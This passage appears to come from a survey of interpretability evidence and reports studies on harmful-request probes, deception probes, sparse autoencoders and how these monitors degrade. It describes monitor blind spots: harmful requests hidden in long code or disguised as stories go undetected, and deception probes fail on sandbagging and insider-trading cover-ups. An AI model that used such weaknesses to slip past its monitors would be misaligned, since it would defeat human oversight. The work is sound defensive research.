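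Rereading only the disagreements also biases the labels towards the probe's answers. In the example, nobody rechecks the 940 cases where the probe and the label agreed. If 30 of those labels are wrong, they stay wrong, and the next probe may score better partly because its training and test labels share the previous probe's errors. Rereading a random sample of the agreements would help, as would collecting labels from people who work with different instructions.

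Thermometry also gained a theory, thermodynamics, that connected temperature with work, pressure and other quantities, whereas harm has no comparable theory. Two companies that start with different labelling rules could build probes that are each consistent and precise but give different results for many requests. Chang accepts this kind of pluralism because he thinks one tradition can develop in several directions. It is harder to accept for someone who has to decide which requests to block and cannot use the probe to settle what "harmful" should mean.

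### Realists and pragmatists

Even researchers who accept fallible evidence disagree about what it is evidence for. Realists think that a good explanation describes a mechanism that exists in the network whether or not anyone has found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view by arguing from the fact that networks generalise. To do well on new inputs, a network has to use regularities in its training data, and it develops internal structure as it learns to do so. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. For example, an explanation of modular addition in terms of carries would give the right sums, but its steps would not match those of a network that uses a Fourier transform.

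Hilary Putnam popularised the "no miracles" argument in the 1970s. It holds that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. A similar argument about a network would be that an explanation probably describes something real if it correctly predicts the effects of hundreds of new interventions.

The usual reply is that false theories have been successful too. Caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, made many correct predictions. The rival explanations of small networks are a more direct problem, since several predict every test result perfectly but cannot all be right. Success is therefore better evidence that a part of the network matters than that a particular description of it is correct. Isaac makes a similar distinction for measurement, where any theoretical description of the stable thing being measured remains open to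 revision.

To choose between descriptions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth. Two of these are

accuracy = P(data available when devising E | E)

fruitfulness = P(later data | E)

where E is the explanation. A third is that the explanation should be hard to vary, which means that no small edit to it increases

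log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose we measure an explanation's length and its fit to the data in bits, and start with "this direction is active on harmful requests". Adding "except in questions about software" makes the explanation 20 bits longer. If the amended version fits the data better by 50 bits, the original was not hard to vary, and we should adopt the amendment. If a second exception, made for one odd prompt, also adds 20 bits but improves the fit by only 6, we should reject it, because the criterion penalises each exception by the length it adds.

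Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and in the XOR network the sparser explanation was the misleading one. Fruitfulness deserves more weight than simplicity because it depends on results the researcher could not have used to build the explanation.

Pragmatists doubt that there is one right description of a network. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones, this is a problem only if one assumes that the network has a single true set of features. Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues are similarly pragmatic. They tie an explanation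 to the questions it should answer and regard prediction and control as possible standards if uniqueness is not required.

Oh defends approximate explanations by arguing that a reliable method can justify beliefs even if nobody can trace how it works. But Oh mainly considers scientists who use a model to learn about something other than the model, such as a disease. These scientists can check a hypothesis against patients, however they arrived at it. Oh accepts that explanations of the model itself may have to meet a stricter standard of truth.

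How much this dispute matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to block harmful requests can use whichever description predicts best on the requests it receives. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden objective needs more than accurate predictions, because a description could predict all the behaviour observed so far and still leave out the mechanism behind such an objective.

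### Asking how a claim could fail

Another approach lists the ways a claim can go wrong and leaves aside the nature of explanation. Lee and colleagues want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they connect each requirement with a use. Repairing a known fault requires a claim that a targeted test could refute. Detecting faulty reasoning behind plausible answers requires a method that finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes. Anticipating failures requires a claim that helps people construct difficult inputs before users come across them.

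They also mention three kinds of validity that researchers use to assess benchmarks. For the harm probe, internal validity would mean its score does not come from a shortcut in the data, such as the word "bomb". Construct validity would mean the probe measures harm and not, say, how alarming a request sounds. External validity would mean the result applies to the setting where someone wants to use the probe.

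These requirements are largely independent. A result can be reproducible but lack construct validity, as when a direction consistently tracks alarming words instead of the concept it is meant to represent. A claim can also be falsifiable and false. The lists are most useful for planning experiments, because each requirement suggests a different experiment. They don't determine how much more confident we should be when several experiments support the same conclusion.

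### When agreement between methods counts

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes agreement between different explanation methods as a criterion of trustworthiness. It cites the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Simple arithmetic shows that the value of such agreement depends heavily on whether the methods are independent.

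Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims that a certain direction influences a model's refusals, and 200 of the claims are true. Assume for simplicity that a true claim passes every test and a false one has a 20% chance of passing any given test. With one method, all 200 true claims pass, along with 160 of the 800 false ones, so a claim that passes has a 56% chance of being true (200/360). With three methods whose errors are independent, only 800 × 0.2³ = 6.4 false claims pass all three, so a claim that passes all three has a 97% chance of being true.

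Now suppose the methods share a flaw, such as a set of prompts in which every harmful request also sounds rude. The flaw makes 10% of the false claims, or 80, pass every test. Each of the other 720 has a 1 in 9 chance of passing any one test, so each method still passes 20% of the false claims and looks as good as before when evaluated alone. But about 81 false claims now pass all three tests.

| Tests passed | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
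|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 160 | 56% |
| Three, independent | 200 | 6 | 97% |
| Three, with a shared flaw | 200 | 81 | 71% |
| A hundred, with the same flaw | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| Three with the flaw and one without | 200 | 16 | 93% |

Adding 97 methods with the same flaw hardly helps, whereas a single method without it removes four fifths of the remaining false claims.

Agreement is worth nothing at all if the individual methods are worthless. BonJour once thought otherwise. He argued that if enough independent witnesses tell the same story, it is probably true, even if no witness has any credibility alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Erik Olsson that this is impossible under the standard definition of independence. Each report multiplies the odds of the claim by

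P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

For a worthless report this ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the idea by defining independence and worthless reports differently, but his definitions are much less widely used.

Isaac's main example of strong agreement is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin derived it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan derived it from the electron's charge, which he measured with drops of oil, and for him Brownian motion was only a source of noise. Neither method assumed the value of the number, so it is impressive that they gave nearly the same one. But both assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count that assumption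 as supported by the agreement in the same way.

Linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all treat a concept as a direction. If all three identify the same direction for harm, that is good evidence about which direction represents harm, provided one does. It is much weaker evidence that the network represents harm as a direction at all, because none of the three methods could easily have found anything else.

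Schuster and Boge add that each method should first give consistent results on comparable cases, because several methods can agree and still all be wrong. The methods also need to bear on the same claim. A successful patch is evidence that the network uses information about harm, but a successful probe shows only that the information is decodable. An experiment that rewrites requests to make them harmless but keeps their alarming words would better corroborate the patch. Patching could give a misleading result because of an unnatural activation, and rewriting could do so because of an overlooked difference in wording, but neither problem would affect both experiments.

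## Do the findings hold when the inputs change?

A probe may score worse on new inputs for three reasons. It may have learned a shortcut that worked only on the old inputs. The network may process the new inputs differently, so that its activations lack information about the property being probed or hold it in another form. Or the new inputs may reveal less about the property, in which case no method could do as well as before.

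### When the inputs reveal less

Garg tested the last explanation on a task where one can calculate exactly how much the inputs reveal. The task is meta-analysis, in which a statistician combines several studies of the same effect, such as the effect of a drug. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance. The true effects also differ between studies, for instance because the patients differ, and nobody reports the variance τ² of these differences. The best weight for a study is

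wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Small transformers, with up to 794,000 parameters, had to predict the overall effect from the studies' estimates and sampling variances. To weight the studies well, they had to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. Garg tested whether probes could predict the logarithm of the total weight, log Σ wᵢ, from the activations.

Suppose two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4. If τ², the variance of the true effects across studies, is 0.3, the first study should get 1.75 times as much weight as the second. If τ² is zero, it should get four times as much. With sampling variances of 1 and 4, the ratios are 3.3 and 4, so τ² matters less for the weights when the sampling variances are larger. It is also harder to estimate, because chance errors hide the real differences between studies.

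Garg shifted the data in this direction, raising the sampling variance's median share of the total from 31% to 71%. The largest model's results were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor (sampling variances alone) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling (everything the model receives) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The activations still contained about the same share of the recoverable information. The probe's R² fell, which on its own would suggest that the representation had deteriorated, but the best possible score fell even further. The same was true when Garg probed for τ² itself. The R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and the best possible score from 0.76 to 0.40, while the share recovered went from 84% to 85%. Conditional probing would have been misleading here, because the gain it measures roughly halved (from 0.58 to 0.31).

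The models' own predictions did get worse on the shifted data, with 12 to 15 times the error. Some of that was unavoidable, since noisier studies make any effect harder to estimate. But Garg found that the models also got worse relative to an ideal estimator that knows τ². Their error was within 3% of the estimator's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times as large on the shifted data. Not knowing τ² should matter less when sampling variance dominates, so this gap probably has another cause. The models may have made worse use of information that their activations still contained.

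Nobody can calculate the exact maximum accuracy for classifying harmful requests. But if a new probe, a person or a language model can classify the new inputs well, those inputs still contain the information needed to classify them.

### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sets, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%. On prompts from other sets, it was much lower:

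| New prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 0.4% to 43% |

The worst result came from a probe on Gemma-3-27B, which fell from 99.4% on familiar prompts to 0% on HarmBench.

These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so a probe with low accuracy may still have ranked the prompts well. The probe that missed all of HarmBench also flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts, so those Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt. Its AUC for separating the two sets could therefore have been anything up to 0.898. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, so we can't tell whether the probe only needed a new threshold or ranked the prompts badly.

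They then ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar prompts, and usually more than 95%. Because counting words and phrases was already this accurate, the probes' near-perfect scores gave little information about the models' activations.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench so that they no longer sounded like typical test prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

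Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful. They conclude that the probes had learned two shortcuts, relying on the phrasing typical of harmful test prompts and on particular trigger words.

The paraphrasing experiment didn't include GPT-4o paraphrases of the original harmful prompts, which would have been a useful control. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the recovery would only show that the probes classify almost anything GPT-4o rewrites as harmless. The missing control doesn't affect the high error rate on the cleaned prompts.

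### Did the probes, the training data or the models fail?

The new prompts contained the information needed to judge whether they were harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models directly, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench.

It is less clear that the activations contained, in a form the probes could have used, information about whether a prompt was harmful. The probes read activations from the prompt alone. Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful changes its activations, and the model may work out the answer only when asked. Fitting new probes to a mixture of all the datasets would have tested more directly whether probes could detect harmfulness from the prompt alone.

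Wang and colleagues argue that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They got similar failures with activations from the first, middle and last layers, with base models as well as chat models, and with two other kinds of classifier. But all these probes learned from the same kind of data. Alpaca contains few harmless requests that sound like attacks, so a probe could do very well in training without learning to tell them from real attacks. The datasets also differ in form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mainly of instructions. This may be why the probes grouped AdvBench and HarmBench with the harmless prompts. Changing the layer or the classifier would not solve either problem.

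Other studies suggest that better training data helps. XSTest has alarming words in both its safe and unsafe prompts, and Tsatsos's probes trained on it beat a classifier that saw only the text. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on data that included harmless cybersecurity requests resembling attacks, or "hard negatives", such as a question about how hackers got into Equifax in 2017. The probe they selected flagged 6.7% of new hard negatives and missed 8.6% of new short attacks. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because the prompts and models differ, but they make it unlikely that probes can learn only superficial patterns. I think the training data is the most likely cause of Wang and colleagues' results.

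### A short request in a long document

Kramár and colleagues faced a different problem with attacks hidden in long inputs. They built test prompts by combining a harmful request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in the matching test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A simple linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 6 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt has ten other tokens, the average is 2.5 and the probe flags it. If it has 10,000 other tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the same request.

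Attention probes learn to give some tokens more weight than others, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh harmful ones in a long prompt. If each of the ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they make up only about 1% of the total weight in a prompt with 900,000 ordinary tokens.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, because the ten harmful tokens still score 6 however much code surrounds them. But a long prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering one.

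The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence. The results on long inputs were:

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
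| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The first two probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. So the information about the attack was still present on long inputs and the linear direction could still detect it, but averaging the token scores hid it.

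The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average and 11% for the selected probe. Evaluations should therefore count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

Training on long inputs worked about as well as the new designs. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes only on shorter inputs, including attacks spread over several conversation turns. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of input.

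Even with this combination, the selected probe missed 26% of new multi-turn attacks, although it had trained on attacks of that type. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Language models that read the prompts also missed many of the disguised attacks (21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), so these failures are not specific to reading activations. The lowest overall error came from using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

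### One deception probe or several?

Deception takes many forms, so a probe that detects one form may miss another. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a popular way to train deception probes. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement either way, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. They left out the activations for the last few tokens so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether the statement is true.

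Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUC averaged 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests a reason. The model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

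They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 57 other pairs of instructions. These included pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The average AUC on the ten datasets was:

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
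| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

The last number is too optimistic because the same data was used to choose and score the probes. To see how much of the advantage was real, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best of the 16 specific probes on one half, and tested all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So the differences between the probes are mostly not due to luck, but finding the best probe still requires labelled examples.

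The researchers also tested whether knowing the kind of deception is enough to choose a probe, using artificial data for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three in only 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Several kinds of deception seem to share a direction. For example, the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery gave highly correlated scores.

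Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. This leaves the organisations exposed to kinds they did not think of. Running many probes at once would cover more kinds, but the false alarms can add up. If each of five probes flags a different 1% of honest answers, together they flag 5%.

### Choosing directions that transfer

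When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers, even where the original probe failed. Some of this success may come from shortcuts within each dataset, but it rules out the possibility that the original probe's scores fell because the new data were impossible to classify.

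Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined this gap more closely by training probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and testing them on three other datasets. In two, the model has traded shares on inside information and then either reports on the trade or answers a question about it. In the third, it deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

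A probe trained on the role-playing data had an AUC of 0.706 on the insider trading reports, 0.874 on the follow-up answers and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to the 100 directions in which the role-playing data varied most. New probes fitted to the other datasets within these directions reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95. The information these probes used was therefore available in directions that the first probe could have used.

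For example, suppose a is high when an answer sounds theatrical and b is high when it contradicts what the speaker knows. In the role-playing data, deceptive answers are high on both, and the probe learns the score 3a + b. In the insider trading data, the probe then scores an honest but theatrical answer (a = 1, b = 0) as more deceptive than a plain lie (a = 0, b = 1), by 3 to 1. A probe that used only b would rank them correctly.

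Yoo and Skapars tested whether any small set of directions works on both kinds of data. They added directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the result on the new dataset, while the probe's coefficients still came from the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe's AUC rose by 0.22 on the insider trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging, which brought it close to the AUC of a probe trained on the new data.

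This procedure needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to prepare for unknown ones. The directions on which the original probe relied most heavily were no better than using everything. A more successful method was to show a language model the role-playing answers that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and ask it how well the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. The 19 directions that it rated highest in two rounds gave these results:

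| Dataset | All directions | Chosen by language model | Chosen using labelled new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. It's encouraging that descriptions of directions can help select useful ones without new data, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't intervene on the chosen directions, so we don't know whether the model uses them when it deceives.

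### Training with very few positive examples

Real examples of a model deceiving its users may be rare, but examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the ordinary examples can make up for the shortage of deceptive ones. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negative examples they had, which was 1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonest answers.

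For the five best probe designs, using all the negative examples raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on emails and 0.055 on honesty. It also improved recall (the true-positive rate) at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The gain nearly vanished when the email probes were tested on text messages. AUC rose by only 0.012, and recall fell by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positive examples, adding negative ones made both measures slightly worse. A likely explanation is that a probe trained on thousands of harmless emails learns what harmless emails look like, which doesn't help much with text messages.

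Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. So the reliability claimed in the title applies to inputs like those in training. Neither task involved a model that was concealing a plan, the case that motivates the study.

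### Dictionaries under a change of inputs

Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries from a particular collection of texts, so they can also work less well when the inputs change. Suppose the activations on those texts vary mainly in their first two numbers, so the dictionary mainly covers those. The autoencoder can reconstruct (3, 4, 0) well, but if a new text produces (3, 0, 4), it may recover little more than (3, 0, 0).

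Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measured this mismatch in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They compared the main directions of the dictionary with those of the activations on newer web pages, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false answers. Neither model's weights changed, so any mismatch came from applying the old dictionary to new inputs.

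Their remedy first rotates the dictionary towards the directions that are active on the new inputs, then refits it to rebuild the new activations. This needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes less than three seconds on these models. To test it, they removed the 32 entries that the dictionary ranked as most important for an answer and measured how far the answer's score fell. A larger fall suggests that the dictionary had identified information that matters to the model. On the prompts designed to provoke false answers, the results for GPT-2, with a close relative of a sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, were:

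| Dictionary | Mismatch | Normalised fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone removed the mismatch completely but made the dictionary worse at identifying what matters, so the mismatch is only part of the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method increased the fall in score only from 0.789 to 0.794. It also changes the directions the entries stand for without changing when they are active, so Lim and colleagues caution that an entry's meaning and effects may change. Anyone relying on the old descriptions would have to check them again.

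### Predicting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can help predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fit two different rules. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

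| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | training |
|) | reject | reject | training |
|)( | accept | reject | new test only |

All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so their accuracy on those strings did not reveal which rule they had learned. On the new strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group accepted any string that started with an opening bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

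Li and colleagues then looked at the attention heads, the parts of an attention module that set how much weight each earlier position gets. Some heads consistently gave different weight, either more or less, to positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", this happens only at the third position. Models with a head that made this distinction on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. This held within both the two-layer and the three-layer models, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain it.

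Li and colleagues tested whether models use these heads to detect violations of the nesting rule and reject strings. They made every head spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that gave violations more weight on the new strings then followed the rule less often, as expected. But models with heads that gave violations less weight followed it more often, so these heads had interfered with the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on new strings.

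The same approach worked for a simple language task. The models had to turn statements into questions, and their training data did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. For "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and moving the main one gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Among 79 models, those with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences tended to move the main one in new sentences. However, disabling these heads left the models' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

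A useful predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is linked to a different response to painkillers. Biderman and colleagues also regard correct predictions about unseen data as a central test of a scientific theory, but add that prediction alone is not understanding, because one can predict a property by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what causes it.

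The bracket experiment also shows that testing interventions only on familiar inputs can be misleading. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6% but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unusual ones.

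Such predictions would be difficult to make for a large language model. Li and colleagues knew the possible rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models that had learned different ones. A developer usually has one model, or a few closely related versions, and may not know which rules to consider.

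## Do the findings hold when the model is served differently or trained further?

A company may keep the same probe for months while the model it monitors changes, as engineers round the weights to save memory and the developer trains the model further. Even if the weights don't change, the same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same activations.

### Same weights, different arithmetic

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Each number in an activation is a sum of thousands of products, and the order in which a graphics chip adds them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. Rounding also depends on the number format. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps the most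 digits, fp16 keeps fewer, and bf16 keeps the fewest but can represent much larger numbers than fp16.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in batch size and numerical format affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or to detect spam, using activations from one batch size and format, and then applied them to activations from others. At the end of the prompt, where both runs had processed the same text, only 0.076% of the classifications changed. When the model ran in fp32 and only the batch size changed, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

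The models then continued each text for 20 tokens, always choosing the token with the highest score. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens for 25%. Over all the comparisons, the share of verdicts that changed was:

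| Token read by the probe | Runs with the same tokens | Runs with different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes were stable, and most of the verdict changes came from changes in the text. At token 20, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction (6,671) as in the other (6,813). For example, accuracy stays the same if 14 verdicts in 1,000 become right and 14 become wrong, even though 28 people get a different result.

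Anyone who probes generated text can use software that fixes the order of the additions, or feed the finished text back into the model under one standard setup. Khatri's two tasks were fairly easy, and the largest batch held only 16 inputs. Khatri expects probes to be more sensitive on harder safety tasks, especially when false alarms must be rare.

A number format can also make activations unusable. Some of Gemma's activations overflowed in fp16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504. At three of the four layers Khatri recorded, every activation became "not a number", so no probe could have worked there.

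### Rounding the weights and training them further

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared its effect on probes with that of further training. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a text contains personal information, and whether an alarming XSTest prompt is really unsafe. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to altered versions of the models.

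Duan used LoRA for the further training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. One correction was trained on general instructions, one on safety, and one on removing personal information from texts. Each case in the table is one combination of model, property, alteration, layer and the probe's training sample.

| Alteration | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
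|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the correction into the weights in advance should give the same model as adding it during each run, apart from rounding. The results were nearly identical, so the training, not the way the model was served, must have caused the damage. Duan also concludes that LoRA is more harmful on a quantised model, but part of the difference may come from what the model was trained on, because the last row covers only the safety correction while the two rows above it average over all three corrections.

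Duan suggests that quantisation does little damage because its purpose is to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

Across all the alterations, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for the personal information probe, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. The personal information probe started out the least accurate, with a median AUC of 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to treat personal information differently. However, training a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe, as the XSTest probe stayed fairly stable even after safety training.

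### Moving the activations back

A probe trained before fine-tuning can fail afterward because fine-tuning has removed the information it used or because it has rearranged that information. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, (a, c), where a is higher for harmful requests and c measures something unrelated, such as formality. The probe reads only the first number. Fine-tuning then changes the activation to (a + 2c, c). A harmless but formal request with a = 0 and c = 2 used to score 0 and now scores 4. The information about harm is still there, because subtracting twice the second number from the first gives a.

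A realignment map makes this kind of correction without labels. One runs the same prompts through the old and the new model, which gives pairs of activations h and h′, and looks for a matrix A that turns h′ back into h as closely as possible, for example by minimising

Σ ‖h − Ah′‖²

In the example, A turns (x, y) into (x − 2y, y). The old probe, with its coefficients w and offset b unchanged, then scores the realigned activation:

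score = w·(Ah′) + b

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, alteration and layer, using prompts that were not in the test. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan's criterion was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or exceeded 0.70. But for personal information, the repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. Two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted to mismatched pairs, made the probes much worse.

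This is good evidence that the information had moved rather than disappeared. The score w·(Ah′) equals (Aᵀw)·h′, so a realigned probe is another linear probe on the new activations. If fine-tuning had given harmful and harmless requests the same activations, no matrix could have separated them. Duan also trained new probes with labels in 42 cases, and these recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC.

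Realignment needs no human labels because the old probe's scores in effect serve as labels. With the least-squares formula above, Aᵀw is exactly the linear probe that results from training on the new activations to predict those scores. Realignment therefore requires keeping the old model or its activations, and the realigned probe will tend to repeat the old probe's mistakes.

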